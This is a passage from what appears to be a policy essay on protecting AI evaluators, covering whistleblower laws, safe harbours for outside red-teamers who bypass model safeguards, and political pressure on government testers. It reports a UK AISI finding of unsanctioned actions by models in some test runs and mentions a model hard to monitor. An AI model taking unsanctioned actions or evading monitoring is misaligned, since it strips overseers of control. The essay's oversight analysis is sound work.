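| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
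| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same group | The same subjects | The same recipients, and the state's emergency management agency |
| EU whistleblower rules, for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a work-related connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, the EU's AI Office or national authorities, and the public in limited cases |
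| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed US law | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, serious dangers and security weaknesses | Federal regulators, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |

None of these lists includes a private evaluator. SB 53 would probably protect a safety researcher in California who told a federal agency that a new model was dangerously hard to monitor, but it would not protect the same disclosure to METR, even if METR understood the problem better. The researcher would have to rely on the company's permission, and disputes over what a company has permitted can end in dismissal, as they did at OpenAI in October.

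Developers can argue for leaving private groups off the list because a public agency has legal duties to protect secrets, whereas almost any organisation could call itself an evaluator. Lawmakers could meet this objection by adding only licensed IVOs or auditors the developer has already hired. They would already have promised confidentiality, and protecting staff who spoke to them would make it harder for a company to control what its own auditor learns.

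The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to let an IVO question its employees, but it would not protect an employee whose answers displeased the company. The broader June draft did have a section on retaliation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections among the draft's main requirements for frontier developers, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft took these protections from earlier bipartisan bills. Obernolte and Trahan left the retaliation section out when they turned the part on frontier developers into a bill.

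The California and Illinois laws also protect only a narrow group of people, and only when they report on a narrow set of subjects. Neither law would protect an economist who thought OpenAI had suppressed a study of job losses, because the economist doesn't manage safety incidents and unemployment doesn't meet the laws' definition of catastrophic risk. In Illinois, employees whom the AI law doesn't cover can still use the state's general Whistleblower Act. The AI-specific rules help most when someone reports a danger that breaks no law, since general whistleblower laws often protect only reports of illegal conduct.

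Large developers in both states must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Under the Illinois act, the company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses. This resembles the anonymous route to the board that current and former OpenAI employees asked for in 2024.

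In the EU, the AI Office opened a secure reporting channel in November 2025. Its main advantages are that it covers a wider range of people and that reports go to a regulator with authority over the models. EU law can also protect someone who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, but a private conversation with an evaluator would not normally qualify. It is unclear how much the EU rules would help an employee in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their main offices and where US courts would hear a dispute over a dismissal.

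AB 1405 will forbid registered auditors to retaliate against their own staff for certain disclosures. An employee who believed that an audit firm had softened a report to keep a client could then raise the matter with more confidence. Employees may be the only people who can reveal this kind of bias, since outsiders see only the finished report.

### Researchers without a contract

Many people test released models without any agreement with the developer. They have no company secrets to keep, but they often have to break the developer's terms of use, for example by bypassing a model's safeguards to see what it will produce. The company could suspend their accounts or, in principle, sue them.

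In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and disclose problems responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to close their accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbour). More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

The threat of losing an account is probably the more common problem, since a company can close one with almost no effort and end a project overnight. Researchers who expect to need the model again may also avoid publishing anything that would annoy its developer. In this way, they can depend on a developer's goodwill almost as much as METR does.

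A company can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal by reading their prompts, and a blanket safe harbour would give criminals an excuse. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, and that people who lost their accounts should have a proper way to appeal. A safe harbour also needs to cover more than security research. Many software companies already protect people who report security flaws, but those protections may not cover someone who shows that a model gives dangerous medical advice, because no one has broken into anything.

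Developers that signed the EU code promised not to retaliate, which applies some of these ideas to them. Elsewhere, a researcher usually depends on the company's own policies, which the company can change. None of the US laws in the first table protects an outside researcher from losing an account.

### Government evaluators

UK AISI, a government institute, is publicly funded, so it doesn't need developers as customers or donors. In August 2026, it reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%) and named the companies' models. The report shows that a public body can publish an embarrassing result about a named company's product, although the 8% rate comes from one set of tests and doesn't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

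UK AISI still tests unreleased models by invitation. Anthropic reportedly left it out of testing Mythos 5.1, and no British law required the company to include it. If an institute's reports become too unwelcome, developers can give it less time for testing or withhold access until after release. The British government also has a reason not to press developers too hard, since most are American and could delay launching their products in Britain.

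The European Commission and the experts it appoints have a stronger legal claim to model access than either METR or UK AISI. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing and fine a company that refuses. These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, so nobody knows yet how readily the Commission will use them or whether it can hire enough people with the necessary skills.

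In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and has no founding statute. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set it up in its present form, as the Washington Examiner points out, and a later secretary could reorganise or close it without asking Congress. The June draft would have established CAISI in law and made it responsible for licensing IVOs. According to DLA Piper, the secretary would still have appointed its director.

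Political pressure can bias government evaluators' work even when no developer has paid them. Ministers can choose which risks an institute studies without altering its results. When the British government renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A small institute may have good reasons to specialise, but elected officials made that choice, and readers of its reports could easily mistake the absence of findings on bias for evidence that there is no problem.

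Political pressure could bias a government evaluator for or against a developer. An administration that wanted its country's companies to win an AI race might delay an alarming report. One that was feuding with a particular company might order repeated tests of its models and publish the worst results. Readers would have trouble recognising either kind of bias, because governments can classify evidence on national security grounds and don't have to explain what they withhold, as METR does when it describes its redactions.

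The FRONTIER Act would extend this risk to private evaluators. The secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary who grants and revokes their licences. The secretary alone would also decide whether to act on a warning of imminent catastrophe. An IVO that criticised a company with friends in the administration could fear losing its licence as well as its contract.

The bill has some safeguards against this. Commerce would have to publish rules stating the grounds for revoking a licence, and expert panels could advise on licensing. Congress's audit office would report every year on the IVOs' independence from the AI industry, though the bill doesn't require it to examine their independence from the government. Adding that requirement would be a small change. Fixed terms for the under secretary and a requirement to publish the reasons for each revocation would also make it harder to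 punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.
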